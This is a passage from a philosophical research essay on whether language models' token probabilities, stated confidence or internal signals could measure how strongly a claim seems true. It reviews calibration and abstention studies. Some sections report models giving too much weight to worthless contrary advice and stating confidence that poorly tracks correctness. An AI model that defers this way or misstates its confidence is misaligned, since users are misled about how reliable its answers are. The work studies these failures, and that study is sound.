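where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit has a 70% chance of being 9, a 20% chance of being 8 and a 10% chance of being 7. These contribute 63 + 16 + 7 = 86. If the units digit has an 80% chance of being 5 and is otherwise 0, it contributes 4. The weighted confidence is then 90%, although the model would most likely write "95%."

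The formula is an approximation because the model's probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit before it, and an ordinary query shows them only for the tens digit the model wrote. For example, the most likely units digit might be 5 after a 9 but 0 after an 8.

On the sentiment test, weighting increased the number of distinct confidence figures from eight to 630, which lets users set a cutoff for accepting answers more precisely. A user who wants at least 98% of the accepted answers to be right would have to reject the least confident 39.7% of answers using the written figures, but only 28.1% using the weighted ones.

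Across four sets of questions, however, weighting raised the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670 and barely changed the ECE. Coarse figures are therefore only a small part of why this model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones so poorly. A more direct test of the lossy-channel view would be whether weighted confidence correlates much better with the answer's token probability than unweighted confidence does.

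Averaging the stated figures from four separate runs worked about as well as weighting the digits, but it took four runs instead of one. Both results support Keeling and Street's point that a single report isn't a direct reading of a model's confidence. The average is less arbitrary than a single report, but it can still be wrong.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that the comparison between token probability and stated confidence can depend on how researchers draw a graph. The graph shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are rejected, and each measure's score is the area under its curve. Stated confidence took only eight distinct values, so its curve has few points. Joining them with straight lines includes cutoffs that no user could choose, and it gave stated confidence a score of 0.758, compared with 0.723 for token probability. Drawing the curves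 as steps avoids this problem, and stated confidence then scored 0.713, while token probability still scored 0.723.

### Changing the wording or the answer

A measure of confidence in a claim should stay about the same when only the wording changes, and it should be able to change when the claim does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with nine models and five ways of measuring confidence. Stated confidence was the most sensitive to changes in the prompt. For one answer from GPT-4o, it ranged from 5% to 95% depending on how the researchers asked, while token probability ranged from 0.80 to 1.00.

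The test by Xia and colleagues was somewhat harder on stated confidence than on token probability. For stated confidence, they varied the request for a rating, sometimes asking for a phrase such as "Almost certain" instead of a number. For token probability, they varied the instruction to answer the question, but every version asked for a short answer. Kim and Kang found that adding a request for a short answer changed token probability the most, so the test probably made token probability look more stable than it is.

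Stated confidence was much steadier when the researchers changed the answer, partly because it responded too little to meaning. On one question, GPT-4o stated 90% confidence in the correct answer and 95% in a different one. Only token probability and P(True) distinguished answers with different meanings better than random numbers did. But token probability was too sensitive, and could change when only the punctuation did.

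Kim and Kang found a similar weakness by putting an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and letting the model write only its confidence. On average, the models' stated confidence in a correct answer was just 5.6 percentage points higher than in a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The models gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer higher confidence in 22%. They weren't accepting everything, since their confidence in answers taken from unrelated questions averaged only 18%.

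Stated confidence in a plausible answer seems to depend partly on how familiar the answer looks. TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative. The main form was usually closer to how the models wrote the answer themselves. The models also gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than wrong answers from other models, even though the prompt did not say who had written them.

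### Deciding whether to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether token-based or stated confidence better predicts when a model will decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

In the first phase, each model had to choose one of four answers. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, after correcting it with temperature scaling, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-phrase scale. In the second phase, they gave the models the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one.

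GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second phase. It had an even chance of abstaining when its token probability in the first phase was about 77%, and each 10-point drop in that probability raised the chance by about 12 percentage points. Token probability predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma 3's internal state while it answered. Adding a direction for high confidence reduced its abstention rate to 7.0%, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. This shows that the direction affects the decision to abstain, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in general. The researchers had found the direction by comparing cases where the best answer was much more probable than the option to abstain with cases where it was not, so adding or subtracting it should change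 how often Gemma 3 abstains almost by definition.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a certain threshold. GPT-4o followed this instruction in a lopsided way. The threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46% at which GPT-4o abstained half the time. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered at any threshold below 80%.

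Token probability and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in these experiments. In all four models, each measure helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other. Stated confidence therefore contains information about what a model will do that token probability lacks. This information isn't just better knowledge of the answer, because stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

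Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe of Gemma 3's internal state just before it answered explained 58% of the variance in token probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Most of the variance the probe explained in each measure could not be predicted from the other measure. The two may therefore each capture part of the information in a single internal state.

### Commitment and correctness

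Kumaran (2026) goes further in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, arguing that stated confidence mainly reflects whether a model is ready to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that it can later abstain. The researcher then shows the model its answer and asks it either to commit to that answer, which will go to an imaginary user, or to reply "I don't know." The model does not answer the question again, as it did in the second phase of the earlier study, so the rating and the choice concern the same answer.

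For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculates

decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting the decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

Four models each took two tests, one of them MMLU-Pro, answering without reasoning first. The gap for stated confidence on the ten-phrase scale was positive in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.13, compared with about 0.02 for token probability. When Kumaran used both measures to predict correctness, adding stated confidence barely improved on token probability alone. It helped much more in predicting the decision.

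Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness even when it measures only the chance of being right, so the gap alone doesn't show that it measures anything else. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence for 100 answers and 80% for another 100, so that 60 of the first group and 80 of the second are right. It commits to every answer it rates at 80% and abstains on the rest. Its stated confidence then predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1. But 60 of the 140 right answers have the lower rating and 20 of the 60 wrong ones have the higher rating, so the AUROC for correctness is only about 0.62, a gap of 0.38.

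Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither decisions nor correctness.

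That depends on where the noise comes in. If it affects only the report, it shouldn't predict the decision. But if it affects the model's estimate and the model acts on that estimate, it will predict the decision without predicting correctness. For example, a student who trusts any answer that contains a famous name will be too confident in some answers and will hand them in. This extra confidence predicts which answers the student hands in but not which are right. It is still part of the student's estimate of whether an answer is right, but the estimate is mistaken.

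In several combinations, the remainder was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran reasonably concludes that the remainder isn't extra evidence of truth. But a systematic mistake could produce the same result, since answers containing famous names might be wrong more often than others.

The evidence from inside the models has a similar limitation. Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, a probe of its internal state could predict its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for decision and correctness were almost perpendicular. This is strong evidence that the model had largely settled its decision before anyone asked for one. However, we should expect a model's internal state to predict its decision better than it predicts correctness, because the model uses that state to make the decision, whereas correctness depends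 on facts that the state may not reflect.

Kumaran also changed Gemma 4's state along the part of the stated-confidence direction that didn't overlap with the token-probability direction. Lowering confidence this way made the model abstain more often, so the decision to abstain depends on something specific to stated confidence. This could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

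Other results fit the view that models commit to an answer when their estimate of its correctness passes a threshold. When Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the request to commit or abstain, the models abstained less often. The models give their ratings before seeing either version of this request, so their readiness to commit can change while the rating stays the same. A more direct test would tell the model how serious a mistake would be before asking for its rating. If the rating measures commitment, it should fall as mistakes become more serious, but if it estimates correctness, it should stay the same.

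The gap also appeared in models that reason before they answer. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. But stated confidence and token probability are harder to compare in these models, because a reasoning model has often reached an answer before it writes the final token. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where both figures were available.

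Kumaran accepts that stated confidence contains some information about correctness, and that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. On that reading, the title's claim is well supported as a description of what stated confidence predicts, but the experiments don't show that stated confidence represents commitment rather than apparent truth.

### Disagreements that remain

Neither token probability nor stated confidence is better calibrated in general. The result can change with the text before the answer, the grading rule, the difficulty of the questions, and even how researchers join points on a graph. Tian and colleagues' finding and the later ones that seem to contradict it could all be correct for the models and methods each study used.

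Poor measurement doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Small models remained overconfident on hard questions even after researchers changed how they asked for a confidence figure. Token probability, when read in a suitable context, usually ranked non-reasoning models' answers better than stated confidence did. Asking for finer-grained figures improved stated confidence only slightly. Stated confidence also barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, even when the models only had to rate an answer researchers gave them.

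The abstention experiments are the best evidence that token probability and stated confidence contain different information. Measurement error in stated confidence could explain a weak correlation between the two. But stated confidence helps predict whether the model later abstains, even after accounting for token probability, and error that arose only when the model wrote its rating wouldn't do that. Some of the difference between the two measures must therefore already be present in the state that guides the model's behavior, whether that state is a readiness to answer or a fallible judgment that the answer is true.

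## Whether any of these quantities could be a seeming's strength

The strength of a seeming in a language model might be the probability of the model's answer, the confidence it states, or the signal it stores just after answering. If strength has to be felt, it may be none of them. Most research on these quantities is about confidence, not seemings, so the arguments for and against each one mostly rely on findings from work on a different question.

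| Condition on strength | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Signal stored after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches to a claim | Only with a rule for grouping wordings | Yes | To an answer, given its question |
| Comes in degrees | Yes | Yes, but often in a few steps | Yes |
| Can stay high when credence falls | Probably not | Perhaps, if the question is about appearances | Unknown |
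| Exists before any report | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pushes toward belief | Toward an answer, at least | Not by itself | Toward standing by an answer |

### Answer probability

The best case for answer probability as a measure of a seeming's strength starts from Tucker's broad version of the inclination account, which includes dispositions that people never notice. A model that gives "David Fincher" a probability of 0.9 is strongly disposed to give that answer, even before anyone asks how sure it is. This disposition also affects the model's behavior, since the model picks its words using these probabilities. In the abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, models with lower answer probabilities also declined to answer more often.

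But a disposition to write a sentence isn't necessarily a disposition to believe it. An actor who knows a part well is strongly disposed to say the next line, whether or not it seems true. Keeling and Street's point about rewording is a further problem, since rephrasing a question shouldn't by itself make a claim seem more strongly true.

The main objection is that answer probability is closer to a final credence than to the weight a seeming adds, because it depends on everything in the prompt. In the epidemic example, a well-calibrated model should give a higher probability that a patient is ill when the prompt adds that the illness has spread, even if the description of the patient stays the same.

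A defender could try to isolate the weight by comparing the model's odds with and without the description. That works when the seeming comes from text that researchers can remove. It's much harder for something the model learned in training, because that knowledge is spread across its parameters and there may be no way to remove one fact without changing anything else.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is at least about a claim. A researcher can name the claim and ask the model about it, and asking is how people usually find out how something seems to someone else. The researcher can even ask about a seeming's strength separately from credence, for example by asking whether the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal and then whether they are unequal.

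But a model could give the right answers even if nothing looks any way to it. Many people have written that the lines still look unequal after measurement, and a model can learn to write the same. Keeling and Street argue more generally that models learn to mimic human language through mechanisms unlike those that produce human speech. A model's report of a credence may therefore have an explanation that doesn't involve any credence. Keeling and Street leave open that such reports could be evidence of credences under the right circumstances.

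A stated figure also doesn't exist until the model writes it, so it can't be a strength that was there before any report. A defender could reply that the figure is only a report of the strength. That seems right, but then the candidate for the strength is whatever the figure reflects. In Gemma 3, the figure partly reflects the signal that the model stores after its answer.

### The signal stored after the answer

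Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether this signal helps a model notice its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer.

When asked to check its answers, Gemma approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Token probability did not help predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.481). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.737), and a probe of the model's state just after the answer was much better than either (0.958), even though the model reached that state before it was asked to check. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, compared with 27% of those it approved.

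Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it. Someone who can't recall who directed a film may still notice that a suggested name is wrong. On their account, writing an answer is like recall, while the signal comes from something more like recognition, so it can indicate that the model's own answer is wrong. This comparison is probably the best argument for treating the signal as a seeming's strength. When someone recognizes a name as right, the answer strikes them as true, which needn't happen when they only produce a name. Gemma could also judge answers it hadn't written, so a similar signal might form after any claim it reads.

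The main objection is that the signal may be a judgment about the answer rather than a seeming. With right and wrong answers pooled, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.986 whether Gemma would approve an answer. A signal that predicts the model's later verdict this well might be an early form of it. Kumaran's argument that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand by an answer raises a similar worry, because someone can be ready to act on a claim that doesn't seem true to them.

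The signal predicts a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, but this is less of a problem, since seemings can be badly calibrated. It matters more whether the signal can differ from the model's verdict. For most people who haven't measured the Müller-Lyer lines, how the lines look would also predict their verdict very well. Their verdict differs from the appearance only when they learn something that overrules it, and the trivia experiment included nothing like that.

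### Contrary advice

Researchers looking for a persisting appearance in a model have to change its verdict on a claim and check whether some measure of the claim's strength stays high. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. They then told it that another model, which they had made up, had agreed or disagreed with its answer, and they gave that model's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. In a neutral condition, they gave no advice. They also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer.

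The researchers measured the probability of Gemma's first answer before and after the advice, even when Gemma switched to the other answer. They corrected these probabilities with temperature scaling.

When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model. In that case, averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma switched 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see.

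Answer probability looks less like a seeming's strength because it depends partly on whether the model is shown its earlier answer, and not only on how plausible the latitude is. People's choices can also affect their confidence, which is a reason to be careful about treating their confidence as a seeming's strength too.

Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. If a model is 80% confident and hears a contrary answer from a source that is right 70% of the time, its odds should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, which leaves it 63% confident. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it only 37% confident, so it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma changed its confidence by about the right amount, 1.095 times what Bayes' rule required.

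The most extreme case is advice with 50% accuracy, which is worthless when there are two options and which the prompt described as "random chance." Gemma was still more likely than not to switch whenever its initial confidence was below about 77%. With advice that was 70% accurate, this threshold rose to 96%, although an ideal reasoner who began at 96% would still have been 91% confident after hearing such advice against its answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but simple deference should also have made Gemma give too much weight to advice that agreed with it.

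None of these results resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Gemma's confidence in its first answer fell as its verdict changed, and it fell further than it should have.

But the experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the same logits that determined the final choice. With only two options, Gemma's first answer could keep more than half the probability only if it was still the more likely choice. Gemma picked its answers at random, weighted by probability, so it might occasionally give the less likely one. Kumaran and colleagues don't discuss this constraint because they weren't looking for seemings. A measure that stays high while the verdict changes would have to come from something other than those logits.

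### Text that contradicts training

Other researchers give models a passage that contradicts something the models learned in training. Models vary widely in how often they follow the passage, according to a review of earlier work in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with other names, and models kept their learned answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages supporting the wrong answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes this difference to the quality of the contrary evidence. In 2022, Chen and colleagues found that models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorized answers less than 3.6% of the time.

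Newer models can also answer wrongly when a passage contradicts what they have learned. In a 2025 study that *Three Regimes* describes, GPT-5.2 got 89.2% of the items right on tasks that called for learned knowledge, but only 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted that knowledge.

These figures measure how often a model's answer changes, but not how strong the old answer remains after a change. If a model keeps its learned answer, its verdict hasn't changed, so the case can't show whether the answer's strength would persist once the model disbelieved it. If the model follows the passage, it might have lost all inclination toward the old answer, or it might still have a strong inclination that the passage outweighed.

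It's also unclear when a new answer reflects a change of verdict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) instructed models in some prompts to rely only on a passage and ignore their memory, and in others to do the reverse. A model that follows the first instruction might give the passage's answer without changing its view of the world, just as a reader can say who committed the murder in a novel without believing it happened.

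*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared language models' internal representations of true and false statements with and without added text. Adding text generally moved the representations of true and false statements further apart, and relevant text usually changed them more than random text did. The internal difference between true and false statements therefore depends on context as well as training. These results don't show whether a true statement's representation comes to resemble those of false statements when the added text denies it.

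*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing persistence. The researchers had models predict the last word of a sentence that came after several others. Their theory implied that false preceding sentences would make the correct word less likely, and the models' predictions were sensitive to them. They then took the difference between the models' average internal states for true and false statements and added it to the models' states. This tended to make the correct word more likely again, even though the false sentences remained.

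The correct word was therefore still recoverable, but that doesn't mean the seeming kept its strength. Someone who can't think of a name may remember it as soon as they hear its first letter. The name was in their memory all along, but before then it didn't strike them as the right answer.

### A familiar claim and a false correction

Suppose a model has learned that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. At the start of a conversation, it reads that an audit of a film archive found that this credit was wrong and that Sofia Coppola directed the film. When someone asks whether Fincher directed it, the model answers no. Does it still seem to the model that he did?

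If strength is answer probability, the seeming that favors Fincher probably doesn't stay strong after the correction. Suppose that before the correction, Fincher's logit was 4 and Coppola's was 0, which gave Fincher a probability of 98%. The correction raises Coppola's logit to 7 and leaves Fincher's at 4, so Fincher's probability falls to 5%. Whatever favored Fincher is as strong as before, but something stronger now favors Coppola. In a second model, the correction removes Fincher's advantage, leaving his logit at 0 and Coppola's at 3. Fincher's probability is again 5%.

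The first model is like a dieter who still wants the cake but has a stronger reason to refuse it, and the second is like a dieter who no longer wants it. Their answer probabilities are identical, so they don't show this difference. Comparing logits wouldn't show it either, because the first model's two logits are each 4 higher than the second's, and adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers would have to trace which parts of each network make Fincher a more likely answer.

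They have some idea of where to look. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Yu and colleagues that some attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, promote memorized answers while others promote answers from the context. If a memory head kept promoting Fincher while the model answered "Coppola," that would look a lot like an outweighed inclination. However, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so a persisting inclination, if there is one, might be in different heads for different questions.

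If strength is stated confidence, the answer depends on what the researcher asks. The model might say there is a 5% chance that Fincher directed the film but that it still seems as though he did. A person in the same position might say the same thing, so it is hard to tell whether the model is reporting anything about itself.

The stored signal depends on the order of the text. If the model answers "David Fincher" and then reads the correction, the signal after its answer can't change, because a model's state at one token never depends on later tokens. The signal would stay high whatever the model went on to conclude, so it would show only how things seemed before the correction. The Müller-Lyer lines, by contrast, still look unequal to someone who already knows they are equal. A fair test therefore requires the model to read the correction before the claim.

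If a seeming's strength has to be felt, none of these measurements settles whether it still seems to the model that Fincher directed the film, because a signal might stay high after the correction without the model feeling anything.

### An experiment to separate strength from credence

None of the studies described here runs the test this example requires, but existing methods would allow it. Researchers would start with claims a model firmly accepts. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a strict criterion to find them, counting something as a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer to every version of a question and rejects the alternatives.

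Researchers could also train the model on invented facts, such as the heights of imaginary mountains, showing it some of the facts five times and others 500 times. This would give them some control over how firmly the model learned each fact, and the model couldn't just repeat what people have written about how convincing these facts are.

The model would then read a correction, followed by the claim, and judge whether the claim is true. The researchers would make clear that the question was about the world, not the correction. They would keep only the claims the model rejected.

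It is important to match these claims by answer probability. A well-learned claim might need a stronger correction than a barely learned one to bring its probability down to 5%. Once both are at 5%, the model has about the same credence in each, assuming that answer probability measures credence. If the well-learned claim still seems more strongly true, some other measure should be higher for it.

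Each view of strength makes a different prediction:

- If strength is answer probability, the matched claims seem equally true. Any remaining difference between them is something other than strength.
- If stated confidence can report strength, the model should give matched claims similar figures when asked how likely they are. It should give the well-learned claims higher figures when asked how true they seem apart from the correction.
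- If the stored signal is strength, it should be higher just after the well-learned claims, even though the model is about to reject them. If the signal is an early verdict, it should be about equally low after both.
- If strength has to be felt, the experiment can't settle which claims seem more strongly true, or whether any do.

A positive result could still reflect familiarity, since the model has seen the well-learned claims more often. This is a serious possibility, because Kim and Kang found that models give more confidence to familiar forms of an answer. To check, researchers could train the model just as often on other invented statements that the training text labels as false. A measure of familiarity would be high for these too, but a measure of how true they seem should not be.

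The quantity would also have to make the model more inclined to believe the claim. If researchers lowered it by changing the model's internal state, a weaker correction should make the model reject the claim. Otherwise, the quantity might be a record of what the model learned that no longer affects its judgments.

### Whether strength has to be felt

Huemer and McAllister take a seeming's strength to be a matter of how it feels, so they would probably not accept even a perfect result as evidence of a seeming. They could say the same about an unconscious signal in a human brain, so this isn't a prejudice against machines.

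Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what effects it has. They could say that a signal is a seeming's strength if it responds to claims, comes in degrees, persists when the model disbelieves a claim, and pushes the model toward belief, because it then does everything that a seeming's strength does.

But someone can be a functionalist about some mental states and not others. Keeling and Street note that Hilary Putnam's original theory applied to all mental states, while Jerry Fodor later applied a computational theory only to propositional attitudes such as belief, which are attitudes toward claims. Someone who follows Fodor can therefore say that models have credences but feel nothing.

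Seemings are a difficult case for this compromise, and Keeling and Street don't discuss them. A seeming is directed at a claim, as a belief is, but many philosophers think it must also feel a certain way to have one. Under Fodor's restriction, a functionalist could count a model's state as a seeming only if that feeling isn't essential. Whether models can have seemings may therefore depend more on the unresolved dispute about what seemings are than on facts about models.

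The numbers could still be useful to someone who thinks that strength has to be felt. If a model does feel something, its stored signal might correlate with how strong the feeling is, as response time does with people's confidence. Researchers could then use the signal to rank claims by how strongly they seem true to the model, assuming that anything does.

It would be very hard to confirm that the signal correlates with the feeling. Psychologists find correlates of feelings by comparing measurements with what people say they feel. But a language model learned to talk about feelings from human text, so the same comparison might show only that the signal correlates with the model's imitation of how people talk about feelings.

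### What strength would justify

If a quantity met all five conditions, Huemer's principle would let it justify the model's beliefs only if it were the strength of a real seeming, which for him means a felt one. Smithies's view of blindsight implies a similar requirement. A reliabilist would ask how often the claims with high values are true, whether or not the model feels anything. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, base models have no beliefs to justify.

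The number is evidence for people who read it, like a thermometer reading, and it can justify their beliefs whether or not anything seems true to the model. How strongly it supports those beliefs depends on how often the number is high for true claims and how often it is high for false ones.

When Gemma judged its own trivia answers, for example, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so its approval has a Bayes factor of 0.98 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.4. About 75.5% of all its answers were right, and approval raises the chance that an answer is right to only about 82%. Rejection is much more informative, because Gemma rejected about 2% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A rejection therefore lowers the chance that an answer is right from 75.5% to about 16%. These figures follow from Gemma's record whether or not its judgments express a seeming.

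A number that stayed high after a good correction would meet the hardest condition on a seeming's strength, but it would often be less useful to readers. Someone who asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* usually wants an answer that takes such corrections into account, and this number would be a poor guide to whether the claim is true. It could still show that the model had learned the opposite of what it now says, which would be worth knowing if the correction turned out to be false.
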